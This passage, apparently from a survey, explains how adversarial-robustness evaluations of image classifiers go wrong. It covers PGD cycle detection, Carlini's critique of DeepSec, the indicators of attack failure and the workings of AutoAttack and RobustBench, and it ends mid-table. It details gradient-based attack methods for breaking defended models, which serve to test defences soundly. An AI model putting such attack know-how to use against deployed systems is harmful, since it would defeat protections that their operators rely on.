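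Cycles can take a long time to form. On that network, one run began a two-point cycle after 845 iterations, and another began a four-point cycle after 934. Cycles of four or more points were much more common on the small CIFAR images than on ImageNet. The researchers found no cycles in the interior of the budget.

### Detecting a cycle

The modified attack works as follows:

1. Start from the original image with an empty list of visited points.
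2. Compute the gradient, take a step by its sign and project the result back into the budget.
3. If the model misclassifies the new point, stop and record a success.
4. If the new point is already on the list, stop and record a failure.
5. Otherwise, add the point to the list and go back to line 2, until the iteration budget runs out.

In the two-input example from the first section, an attack with steps of 0.3 alternates between the origin and (0.3, −0.3). Because the algorithm doesn't put the starting point on the list, it stops this attack at the third iteration instead of the second.

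To save memory, the program stores a hash of each point, a short number computed from all its values, instead of the point itself. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, which take about 0.6 megabytes in single precision, so storing every point for 1,000 iterations would take 0.6 gigabytes for each image under attack. At eight bytes per hash, 1,000 iterations take eight kilobytes.

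The simplest hash was slow because it required copying the whole perturbation from the graphics processor to the main processor. Doldo and colleagues replaced it with a faster one, which multiplies the perturbation by a fixed random vector and hashes the resulting number. This makes accidental matches more likely. In single precision, that number can take only about eight million values between one power of two and the next, and any of the half a million pairs among 1,000 points could match. A false match would stop the attack too early, making the model look more robust than it is if the attack would have succeeded later. The measured accuracies show no sign of this problem.

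### Why stopping leaves robust accuracy unchanged

Write one PGD iteration as a function F that turns the current perturbation into the next, $\delta^{t+1} = F(\delta^t)$. If the attack returns to an earlier point after k iterations, so that $\delta^{t+k} = \delta^t$, then applying F to both sides any number of times gives

$$\delta^{t+k+j} = \delta^{t+j} \quad \text{for every } j \ge 0.$$

Once the attack starts to cycle, it only returns to points that the model has already classified correctly. Extending this run from 1,000 iterations to a million would therefore not make the model misclassify the image.

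The argument requires F to stay the same throughout. A defence that randomizes its inputs breaks this condition, because the same point can give a different gradient on the next visit. So does batch normalization in a network left in training mode. Small rounding differences on a graphics processor could also break it in principle, since they can flip the sign of a near-zero gradient.

F must also depend only on the current point. Momentum violates this because it carries over part of earlier steps, and so does Auto-PGD's changing step size. A program could store the momentum and step size along with the point, but exact repeats would then be much rarer. They should also be rare in ℓ2 attacks, where each step follows the gradient's exact direction instead of moving every pixel by the same amount. The paper tests only ℓ∞ attacks.

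### Savings on twelve models

Doldo and colleagues attacked twelve defended models from RobustBench, with budgets (ε) of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. They used steps of ε/4 and at most 1,000 iterations. The iteration counts below are totals for the whole test set, in millions, and the last column covers only images on which the attack failed.

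| Model | Robust accuracy | Iterations, PGD | Iterations, with cycle detection | Reduction | Median per surviving image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.15% | 29.1 | 2.7 | 90.8% | 82 |
| Swin-L | 59.27% | 29.4 | 2.6 | 91.0% | 79 |
| XCiT-S12 | 42.70% | 21.4 | 2.2 | 89.9% | 88 |
| ViT-B-ConvStem | 55.03% | 27.6 | 16.1 | 41.7% | 578 |
| MixedNUTS | 67.52% | 33.8 | 2.8 | 91.8% | 72 |
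| **CIFAR-100** | | | | | |
| Adaptive smoothing (EDM) | 44.93% | 4.5 | 4.4 | 1.7% | 1,000 |
| XCiT-L12 | 38.93% | 3.9 | 0.17 | 95.6% | 37 |
| WRN-70-16 | 48.19% | 4.8 | 0.18 | 96.2% | 34 |
| Adaptive smoothing (TRADES) | 40.22% | 4.1 | 4.0 | 1.7% | 1,000 |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.01% | 6.2 | 3.4 | 45.8% | 442 |
| XCiT-L12 | 59.05% | 5.9 | 0.27 | 95.4% | 40 |
| ResNet-18 (DDPM) | 59.61% | 6.0 | 0.22 | 96.4% | 33 |

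Cycle detection did not change robust accuracy for any of the twelve models. On four of the five ImageNet models, it cut the number of iterations about tenfold.

The totals in the PGD column already reflect stopping each attack when it succeeds. ConvNeXt-L classifies 38,740 of the 50,000 unaltered images correctly, so 1,000 iterations on each of those would total 38.7 million. Stopping on success reduces that to 29.1 million, and cycle detection reduces it further to 2.7 million. Cycle detection matters most for robust models, because images that survive the attack would otherwise use the full iteration budget.

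The table doesn't clearly support the paper's claim that the method works best on larger datasets. CIFAR-100 has two of the largest reductions as well as the two smallest. Both models with the smallest reductions use a defence called adaptive smoothing, so the defence may matter more than the dataset.

In most cases, running time fell by nearly as much as the number of iterations. But it fell by only 35% for the network of Carmon and colleagues, and the attack became up to 2% slower on the two adaptive smoothing models. The reductions are also smaller when the maximum number of iterations is low. With a maximum of 100, several models showed reductions of 20% to 60%, and a 20-step attack would usually end before a cycle formed.

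### Early and late successes

Successful attacks took a median of two or three iterations for every model, and the mean was never above eight. Three steps of ε/4 change a pixel by at most three quarters of the budget, so at least half of the successfully attacked images had adversarial examples within that smaller limit. The median for an undefended ImageNet network was also three.

A few images take much longer. The paper also reports results for cycle detection with a maximum of 500 iterations on the seven CIFAR models. Raising the maximum from 500 to 1,000 did not change robust accuracy on the four models that cycled quickly. It lowered robust accuracy by 0.01 percentage points for the network of Carmon and colleagues, and by 0.09 and 0.08 points for the two adaptive smoothing models, which is one, nine and eight of the 10,000 test images.

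So 500 iterations were nearly enough for these seven models with this step size and starting point. Doldo and colleagues write that some images need thousands of iterations, but their tables can't show such cases because no run went past 1,000. Late successes can be far more common on other models, as they were on the logit-paired networks.

### Whether the libraries stop on success

Doldo and colleagues reported in 2025 that the standard PGD attacks in Foolbox, CleverHans and ART ran for the full number of iterations even after finding an adversarial example. This still appears to be true of Foolbox. Its current documentation lists no option to stop PGD on success, although the library's Carlini-Wagner attack has one. In older versions, iterative gradient attacks also had such an option, called `return_early`.

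The loop in the TensorFlow version of CleverHans stops only after completing the requested number of iterations. The IRT SystemX copy of the PyTorch version has no setting for stopping early either. ART's current behaviour is unconfirmed.

The missing check wastes the most computation when the model is weak. If an undefended network misclassifies every image after about three iterations, a 1,000-iteration attack without the check runs over 300 times as many iterations as it needs.

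The number of iterations can also change the result if the attack returns only its last image. Suppose a run settles into a cycle of two points and the model misclassifies only one of them. The image might then count as robust after 100 iterations and as broken after 101. PGD with cycle detection is therefore equivalent to PGD without it only if both versions check for success at every iteration.

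### Other ways to spend an iteration budget

Once an attack starts to cycle, further iterations add nothing, so a researcher who detects the cycle can use the remaining iterations to restart the attack. On ResNet-18, surviving images took 35 iterations on average, so a limit of 500 would allow roughly 14 runs. Doldo and colleagues tried this on the seven CIFAR models. It lowered robust accuracy only slightly, by 0.27 points on ResNet-18 and by no more than 0.34 on any model.

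*AutoAE* divides its iterations among several attacks. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) describes it as a greedy algorithm that does this at one fixed perturbation budget, ε. A division that works well at one ε may work poorly at another, so a researcher who wants the whole curve of accuracy against ε might have to repeat the search.

Hou and colleagues instead try to reduce the computation in each iteration. The image and the signals inside the network change only slightly from one iteration to the next. In an undefended ResNet-18, the input to the seventeenth layer changed by 47% at the first measurement and by 16% two iterations later, while the input to the first layer changed by about 1% throughout. Their attack, Spiking-PGD, measures this relative change at each layer. If the change is below a threshold, the attack reuses the layer's previous output instead of computing a new one.

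Reusing an output would normally cut off the gradient, because the stored output no longer depends on the current image. Spiking-PGD therefore manually passes the gradient at the stored output back through the layer. The resulting gradient is approximate, so Spiking-PGD, unlike cycle detection, follows a different path from ordinary PGD and can give a different robust accuracy.

Hou and colleagues tested Spiking-PGD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, using the computation required for 20 full PGD steps as the reference. With equal computation, their attack reduced accuracy more than PGD and two related attacks did, and the gap was largest when computation was most limited. They measured computation by the share of full-precision operations, but the attack still has to pass gradients back through every layer, so running time may fall by less than computation does.

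The method may be more useful in adversarial training, which needs new adversarial examples throughout. Hou and colleagues started with a threshold of 0.1 and lowered it to zero over 200 epochs. Robust accuracy dropped sharply between epochs 25 and 50 but recovered as the attack became more exact. The best clean and robust accuracies nearly matched those of ordinary adversarial training, with less than 30% of the computation. In an evaluation, though, reducing the computation for a 20-step attack doesn't reveal whether 1,000 steps would have broken more images.

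### Success, a cycle and a levelled loss

Durgule took 20 steps to be enough because the average loss on clothing images levelled off before the twentieth. This check is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a successful attack or a cycle.

The average loss can look flat while the attack is still making progress on some images. If the loss rises by 0.05 per iteration on 1% of the images and stays constant on the rest, the average rises by only 0.0005 per iteration, too little to see on most plots. Even for a single image, a loss that has stopped rising may have reached a local maximum, or it may be crossing a flat region before it rises again.

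A run can also be stuck while its loss keeps changing. In the two-input example with steps of 0.3, the margin alternates between 0.05 and 0.095 forever, so further iterations are useless. The cycle proves only that this run will fail. Steps of 0.1 from the same starting point succeed at the third iteration, so the model is not robust on that input. The restarts on ResNet-18 show that a failed attack does not prove robustness on real images either, since the 0.27-point drop means that at least 27 images that had survived the first attack were not robust.

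Only a success settles whether the model is robust on that image.

Durgule also warns against using the loss to judge robustness. Two of his adversarially trained networks ended with similar average losses at ε = 0.1, 0.388 and 0.440, but had robust accuracies of 8.35% and 68.24% at ε = 0.2. Their accuracies at ε = 0.1 were also similar, 72.98% and 75.26%, which weakens the comparison. It mainly shows that the loss at one perturbation budget is a poor guide to accuracy at another.

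He found that the iteration at which each image first failed was more informative. For images that survive, this number is known only to exceed the iteration budget. Cycle detection separates survivors whose runs have provably ended from those that ran out of iterations. On ResNet-18, the average was 35 iterations, so at most 3.5% of the survivors can have used all 1,000. On each of the adaptive smoothing models, at least half of the survivors used all 1,000, and a longer run could still change the result for those images.

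## DeepSec and the indicators of attack failure: finding faults in attack code

Running an attack for longer can fix one that stopped too early, but it can't fix errors in the attack's code. In 2019, Ling and co-workers published DeepSec, a platform that ran 16 attacks against 13 defences. They had rewritten the attacks and defences to fit one interface, and concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, studied the code for four of the attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each. By his account, most of the defences had no robustness against the best attacks known at the time.

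### Faults visible in DeepSec's published numbers

DeepSec's attacks succeeded too rarely against a digit classifier that had no defence:

| Attack on MNIST | Success in DeepSec | Success elsewhere | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own version, same network |
| JSMA, which changes only a few pixels | 76% | 95% | CleverHans version |
| Basic iterative method, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published result |
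| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published result |

The FGSM row is the best evidence, because both versions attacked the same network. Carlini ran DeepSec's version 16 times and got a mean success rate of 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Chance can't explain the gap, since 66% is almost five standard deviations above that mean. The spread is also odd, because FGSM has no random step and should give the same result every time on the same model and images.

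DeepSec reported no error bars. If two attacks each vary by 6.8 points, the results of single runs must differ by about 19 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Carlini writes that many of DeepSec's comparisons between attacks would not be statistically significant.

Another table made a weak attack look more effective than its stronger, iterative version because the two success rates were calculated over different numbers of images. The least-likely-class attack (LLC) takes one gradient step towards the class that the model ranks last, and the iterative form (ILLC) repeats that step. DeepSec tested each defence only on images that had already fooled the undefended network. LLC had produced 134 of these from 1,000 attempts, and ILLC had produced 1,000. Against PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, DeepSec reported success rates of about 39% for LLC and 16.3% for ILLC. These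 correspond to about 52 and 163 images, so ILLC fooled the defended network more often.

Attacks on MNIST also appeared to be less successful with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.6 than with one of 0.2. Every change within the smaller limit is also within the larger one, so a competent attacker can't do worse with the larger limit. In an early draft of the critique, Carlini attributes the anomaly to FGSM, which can overshoot, as it did in the two-input example. Limits of 0.5 or more are meaningless in any case, because they let the attacker turn every image solid grey. Carlini also points out in the draft that DeepSec's table of settings gave no iteration count for any gradient-based attack, so readers could not tell how long the attacks had run.

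DeepSec ranked defences by their average accuracy over all the attacks. Suppose one defence keeps 90% accuracy against nine attacks and 0% against a tenth, while another keeps 50% against all ten. The first would rank higher, with an average of 81% against 50%, but an attacker facing it would use the tenth attack. DeepSec's averages also mixed threat models, with ℓ∞ attacks making up half the total, ℓ2 attacks 45% and ℓ0 attacks, which limit the number of changed pixels, 5%.

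On CIFAR-10, a weak form of adversarial training had the highest average, although earlier work had found it inferior to the PGD version. DeepSec's code for PGD adversarial training may have contributed to this result, since it mixed clean images into the training loss, used a small network, and trained for 20 epochs instead of 83.

DeepSec's most serious problem was its experimental design, which created adversarial examples on an undefended network and then tested the defended networks on them. A defended network can pass this test just by differing from the undefended one. In a discussion on the project's GitHub page, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), Carlini compared such a network to a computer that stores the bytes of a number in an unusual order. Existing malware would fail on that computer, but it would be no more secure.

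### The reply from DeepSec

The owner of the DeepSec repository replied that the paper states that it assumes a non-adaptive setting, in which the attacker knows the model but not the defence. The owner also argued that an adaptive attack depends on its designer's skill, so nobody can prove that it is the best one. In a separate discussion, *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019), the owner defended averages as a measure of statistical security, noting that people consider Windows 10 more secure than Windows XP although neither withstands every attack.

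The point about skill is fair and applies to every robust accuracy figure, but it doesn't justify DeepSec's design, because a researcher can run ordinary PGD directly on a defended network without adapting it. Comparing defences doesn't require an average either. Carlini answered that under the strongest known attacks at ε = 0.031, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues keeps roughly 45% accuracy and the PixelDefend defence keeps 9%. He asked for the paper's main conclusions to include the words "transfer-only", and reported that a speaker at another security conference had already quoted DeepSec as evidence that defences work in the white-box setting.

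Ecosyste.ms' *DEEPSEC* lists the last code upload as 21 May 2019, less than three months after Carlini opened these discussions. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) repeats his main criticisms and describes a platform that runs each defence from its original code and trained weights instead of a rewritten version.

### Six failures and how to measure them

Carlini found DeepSec's faults by reading code and noticing implausible numbers. In 2022, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, including Carlini, proposed a more systematic method. Their paper, *Indicators of Attack Failure*, lists six ways a gradient-based attack can fail, with a measurable indicator and a remedy for each. Two of the six were previously unknown.

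Some models give the attack no usable gradient because part of the model is not differentiable or the numbers saturate. The indicator fires if computing the gradient causes an error or returns exactly zero. The attacker fixes this by replacing the part responsible with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, as Athalye and colleagues did with thermometer encoding.

Other models have gradients that are too noisy to follow. To detect this, Pintor and colleagues compare the loss L₀ at an image with the losses L₁ to Lₛ at s random points very close to it:

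$$V = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right).$$

The test uses 100 points within a distance of 0.001 and flags a problem if V is at least 10%. The exact threshold hardly matters, since V averaged 0.41 and 1.0 for the two noisy models tested and was close to zero for the others. The remedy is to average the loss over many random draws, so that the noise cancels out.

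An attack may also stop before it has finished, because it has too few iterations or a poor step size. Let $B_t$ be the highest loss reached by iteration t. The indicator is the share of the total progress that came in the last k of n iterations:

$$D = \frac{B_n - B_{n-k}}{B_n - B_0}.$$

With k = 10, the indicator triggers if D is at least 1%. If the loss rises from 1.0 to 3.0 over a run and 0.1 of that rise comes in the last ten iterations, D is 5%, and the attack needs more iterations or a different step size. For an attack of only ten iterations, D is 100% if the loss rises at all, so the indicator flags every such attack.

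Some attacks ignore part of the defence. A researcher might remove a detector or a compression step and attack the remaining network, hoping the results also fool the full system. The indicator fires if an altered image fools the simplified model but not the real one. The researcher then has to design a better approximation of the whole defence, which Pintor and colleagues concede is hard to automate.

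### Attacks that throw away their successes

One of the two new failures is a coding fault in which the attack returns only the last image, even if an earlier one fooled the model.

Here is an invented run of six iterations. The loss is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the true class, so the model is wrong whenever the loss is positive.

| Iteration | Loss | Model's answer | Best image so far |
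|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.60 | Right | 0 |
| 1 | −0.25 | Right | 1 |
| 2 | −0.05 | Right | 2 |
| 3 | 0.08 | Wrong | 3 |
| 4 | −0.03 | Right | 3 |
| 5 | 0.07 | Wrong | 3 |
| 6 | −0.02 | Right | 3 |

The faulty attack returns the image from iteration 6, and the researcher records the model as robust on this input. A correct version saves the image from iteration 3 and returns that. With a limit of five iterations, the faulty version would have ended on a success by chance, so one extra iteration makes the model look more robust.

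Pintor and colleagues found this fault in the PGD code of ART, CleverHans, Foolbox and Torchattacks, the four most widely used Python attack libraries. The appendix to *Indicators of Attack Failure* lists ART 1.11.0 and Foolbox 3.3.3 among the affected versions. It recommends repeating defence evaluations that relied on this code once the fault is fixed.

The "silent success" indicator fires when the image an attack returns is not adversarial but an earlier point in the run was. It fired on 23% of images in the original evaluation of the k-winners-take-all defence. That attack had left the model with 67% accuracy on 100 images, so counting the silent successes would by itself have lowered the figure to 44%. The indicator never fired on an adversarially trained network, where the loss rose smoothly. The fault therefore does most harm when the loss jumps up and down, which is also when a defence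 most needs careful testing.

Researchers can fix this without waiting for a library update by adding a few lines of code around the attack to keep the best image seen so far. This adds almost no computation, because the attack already passes each image through the model to compute the gradient.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack has a related fault, since it returns the original image whenever it finds no adversarial example. This is harmless if the researcher tests the images on the same model that the attack ran on. But if they test them on a different model, the original image has almost no chance of fooling it, whereas the highest-loss image the attack found might have.

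### Attacks that get stuck even without a budget

In the other new failure, which is unrelated to faulty code, the attack gets stuck in a flat region or at a local optimum where the model's prediction is still correct, and more iterations don't help.

Pintor and colleagues detect this by removing the perturbation budget and attacking again. An adversarial example must now exist, because the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. If the attack still fails, its search is faulty. They run this test on ten images and report a problem if any attack fails.

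An attack can get stuck against deep neural rejection, a defence with an extra output class for suspicious inputs. The attack may move an image away from its true class and into the region that the defence rejects, where the gradients no longer help it reach an ordinary wrong class. Running the attack longer wouldn't help, so the attacker needs a different loss that accounts for the rejection class. Choosing that loss requires some understanding of the defence.

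### Seven defences before and after the repairs

Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated seven published defences on 100 test images each. Other researchers had already found that most of the original evaluations were wrong, so this was mainly a test of whether the indicators would have caught the errors. The table shows robust accuracy. It also includes results for two versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy loss and one with a loss based only on the model's raw scores.

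| Defence | Main problems detected | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, raw scores | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | No usable gradient | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Noise, silent successes, unfinished runs | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Noise, silent successes, unfinished runs | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
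| Ensemble diversity | Unfinished runs | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | Unfinished runs, stuck attacks | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression with a reverse sigmoid layer | No usable gradient, poor transfer | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | Unfinished runs, stuck attacks | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The repairs lowered accuracy by 32 to 94 points, far more than the sampling error with 100 images. For JPEG compression, the attacks behind the 74%, 51% and 70% entries ran on the undefended network because the defended version has no usable gradient.

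Ensemble diversity trains several networks to make different errors. Its original evaluation used ten PGD steps of 0.003 with a budget of 0.031, so a pixel starting at its original value could move by at most 0.030, just short of the budget. Changing only the number of steps, from ten to 100, lowered accuracy from 48% to zero.

K-winners-take-all keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, making the loss jump, as SecML-Torch's *Defeating Noisy Gradients* explains. Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 noisy copies of the image, kept the best point of each run and allowed more iterations. Even then, two of their indicators still fired for some images, so the true accuracy may be below 9%.

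The defence "turning a weakness into a strength" adds detectors to an ordinary network. Its designers had written their own PGD, which multiplied the step size by the raw gradient instead of its sign. If a gradient entry is 0.001, a step size of 0.01 moves that pixel by 0.00001, and 50 steps cover about a sixtieth of the budget. Pintor and colleagues used the sign and doubled the number of steps. The evaluation of deep neural rejection had the same fault, and no earlier study had shown that this evaluation was wrong.

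Auto-PGD did slightly better than the repaired attack on defensive distillation and deep neural rejection, but only with the right loss. On distillation, accuracy under attack was 99% with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the raw-score loss, so a researcher who had used only cross-entropy would have thought the defence nearly perfect.

No indicator fired for either of the two control models, an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained one with 48%. Pintor and colleagues then ran Auto-PGD on six more recent defences and found that it sometimes failed on each of them even with no limit on the perturbation size. They call all six evaluations unreliable, which is a bit strong. For five of the models, between two and five of the ten unbounded attacks failed, and the paper doesn't report a better attack that lowers their accuracy. The indicator detects a weakness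 in the attack but doesn't measure how much the reported robustness is overstated.

### Basic checks on an evaluation

A researcher can find many of these faults without special software. The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues recommends several checks, and failing some of them is also a symptom of gradient masking:

- More iterations should never raise robust accuracy. A correct attack keeps its earlier successes, so an increase suggests that it returns only the last image.
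- An attack with no perturbation budget should succeed on every image. Pintor and colleagues turned this check into an indicator.
- A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box attack.

A larger attack budget should not increase the defence's accuracy, and FGSM should not outperform PGD. Small exceptions may be due to random starts, but a gap of several percentage points needs an explanation.

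Researchers don't always make these checks or act on the results. Pintor and colleagues note that thirteen defences published after the guide had inflated robustness figures. In 2024, a leading security conference accepted a paper on Sabre, a defence whose designers reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time at ε = 8/255, compared with 29% for the best earlier defence. Carlini (2024) wrote in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that the Sabre paper made mathematically impossible claims and did not follow recommended evaluation guidance, and that its own figures contained all the evidence needed to see that the evaluation was wrong.

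*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) shows that a bug in Sabre's evaluation code masked the gradients. Correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. Sabre's designers then added a new component to the defence, but it contained another bug. Changing one more line reduced robust accuracy to below the baseline's.

An evaluation can also pass all three checks and still be wrong. For example, if ε is far too small because it is on the wrong pixel scale, the checks can pass even though the reported accuracy is much too high.

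The indicators can also miss failures. None of them flagged the repaired attack on defensive distillation, even though it missed an adversarial example that Auto-PGD found for the one remaining image. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can reveal known kinds of bugs but can't prove that a program is free of bugs.

DeepSec's FGSM would probably have passed too. FGSM takes only one step, so it has no iteration count to raise, and even a correct implementation can fail with no limit on perturbation size, because the single step may overshoot. Carlini exposed the fault by running another implementation on the same network. Cinà and colleagues later made the same kind of comparison across whole libraries.

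## AutoAttack and RobustBench: one fixed attack for every defence

A correctly coded attack can still fail if its user picks a poor step size or loss. In 2020, Croce and Hein tried to remove those choices by building AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model. They ran it on more than 50 defended networks, and accuracy was almost always lower than the designers of the defence had reported. Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

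### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

The user of Auto-PGD (APGD) chooses only the iteration budget. In the ℓ∞ version, the first step is 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range, so the attack explores widely at the start. It then reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. With 100 iterations, these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, APGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

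- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The attack kept its step size at the last checkpoint, and its highest loss has not risen since.

After halving the step size, the attack resumes its search from the point with the highest loss so far. At ε = 8/255, the step size starts at 16 brightness levels, and eight halvings would reduce it to a sixteenth of a level.

The second condition is meant to detect cycles. Suppose the loss rises slightly for four steps, drops back to where it began on the fifth, and repeats. About 80% of the steps raise the loss, so the first condition doesn't apply, but the highest loss never improves.

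APGD also has a momentum term, which carries over part of the previous move. If z is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach from $x^t$, the next point is

$$x^{t+1} = P\big(x^t + 0.75\,(z - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big),$$

where P stands for projection into the perturbation budget and the valid pixel range.

The two-input example from the first section, in which PGD with steps of 0.3 never succeeded, shows what momentum can do. With steps of 0.6, which is APGD's starting value for that budget, plain PGD would alternate between two opposite corners. APGD escapes:

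| Iteration | Where a plain step would land | Where APGD lands | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.3, −0.3) | 0.095 |
| 2 | (−0.3, 0.3) | (−0.075, 0.075) | 0.081 |
| 3 | (0.3, −0.3) | (0.1125, −0.1125) | 0.035 |
| 4 | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.15) | −0.0625 |

The model makes an error at the fourth iteration, well before the first checkpoint. Momentum kept the attack from reaching the corners, and the gradient at one of the points between them led to the error.

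APGD's checkpoints depend on the iteration budget, so a run of 100 iterations differs from the first 100 iterations of a run of 1,000. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss rose more slowly with a larger budget but ended higher. To plot accuracy against iterations, a researcher therefore has to run APGD again for each budget.

### Why cross-entropy fails on rescaled logits

If $z_i$ are a model's logits and $p_i$ the probabilities it computes from them, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

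$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

If the model is right, multiplying all its logits by a large constant pushes $p_y$ towards 1 and every other $p_i$ towards 0. The gradient then shrinks, as in the loss sensitivity example, and can disappear. Suppose the logits are 10, 7 and 4, with the true class first. The true class has a probability of about 0.95, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying the logits by 100 reduces the second class's probability to about $e^{-300}$, or $10^{-130}$. The smallest positive number in single precision is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero.

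Croce and Hein found that PGD with cross-entropy was ineffective against the CIFAR-10 defence from *Controlling Neural Level Sets* because the gradient was zero for nearly every pixel value. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more successful.

Their remedy was the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. With the logits sorted from highest to lowest as $z_{(1)}, z_{(2)}, z_{(3)}$ and so on, it is

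$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The numerator is the margin. Dividing it by another difference of logits cancels any common factor, so the example gives −3/6 = −0.5 before the multiplication and −300/600 = −0.5 after it. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because using the second-highest would make the loss −1 for every correctly classified image, with no gradient. DLR therefore needs at least three classes. A targeted version, which aims at one chosen wrong class, replaces the third-highest logit with the average of the third- and fourth-highest, so it needs at least four classes.

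Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models trained to withstand ℓ∞ attacks. The table gives average robust accuracy for APGD and for the PGD version that most often did best.

| Loss | Best PGD version | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The choice of loss mattered much more than the step-size rule. Switching from PGD to APGD lowered accuracy by one or two points, while switching from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by four or five. The plain margin loss was nearly as good as DLR on average, but on individual models it was up to 21 points worse and never more than five points better.

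APGD beat the best of the six PGD versions on 32 to 37 of the 43 models, depending on the loss. The exceptions were mostly models with masked gradients, where a constant step size of 2ε worked best. Mosbach and colleagues had also found that large steps help on a bumpy loss surface.

### The four attacks

AutoAttack runs APGD with cross-entropy, APGD with the targeted DLR loss, FAB and Square Attack. It counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it.

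FAB is a minimum-norm attack, so it tries to keep the total change to the image small. It treats the model as linear around the current point and moves towards the nearest estimated boundary between two classes. Square Attack changes randomly chosen square patches of the image and keeps a change if the model's scores get worse for the true class. AutoAttack includes it mainly because it uses no gradients, so masked gradients don't affect it directly.

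The targeted DLR attack and FAB each make nine runs of 100 iterations, targeting a different wrong class in each run. Nine runs cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only the nine highest-scoring of 999 on ImageNet. APGD with cross-entropy makes one run of 100 iterations, and Square Attack makes 5,000 queries. Running all four on one image takes at least 8,800 forward and backward passes through the model, compared with 40 for one 20-step PGD run.

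Targeting each class in turn is worth the extra computation. Against feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training, untargeted DLR with five restarts reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 48.96%, while the targeted version reduced it to 37.29%.

### Forty-nine defences measured again

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models with AutoAttack and measured lower accuracy than published for all but one. The exception, from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, scored 0.03 points higher than published. The paper had tested it with 180 restarts of a 200-step attack, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

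The typical correction was about four points. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 models, and by more than 30 points for eight of them. The following CIFAR-10 results include three large corrections and two small ones. ε is 8/255 except in the last two rows, where it is 0.031.

| Defence | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
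| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Neural level sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

APGD with cross-entropy was no better than the original evaluation on feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training, because a well-chosen step size could not make up for the wrong loss. Square Attack was by far the best single attack on k-winners-take-all, where FAB never succeeded, but it was weaker than the DLR attack on the other four defences.

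None of the four attacks was best on every model. Cross-entropy APGD was up to 89 points worse than the best attack on the same model, Square up to 70, and FAB up to 59. The targeted DLR attack was always less than 12 points behind.

Croce and Hein also tested nine models with random components. They averaged 20 gradients before each APGD step, left out FAB, and judged each change in Square Attack by its average effect over 20 passes. Accuracy was lower than reported for all nine models, and by more than 10 points for seven.

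### RobustBench's rules and its table in 2026

RobustBench ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. To make a fixed attack more trustworthy, the benchmark's maintainers restrict which models they accept. According to RobustBench's guide to its code, a model's gradients must in general be non-zero, its output must not vary at random, and it must not solve an optimization problem each time it classifies an image. A defence that rounds its input breaks the first rule. An optimization loop increases the computation needed for exact gradients, which can deter attackers without making the model more robust.

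The CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255 has stopped growing. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, counted 98 defended models in it, none newer than 2024. By September 2025, the last upload to RobustBench's code was already five months old. These are the top five entries:

| Rank | Network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Lowest known |
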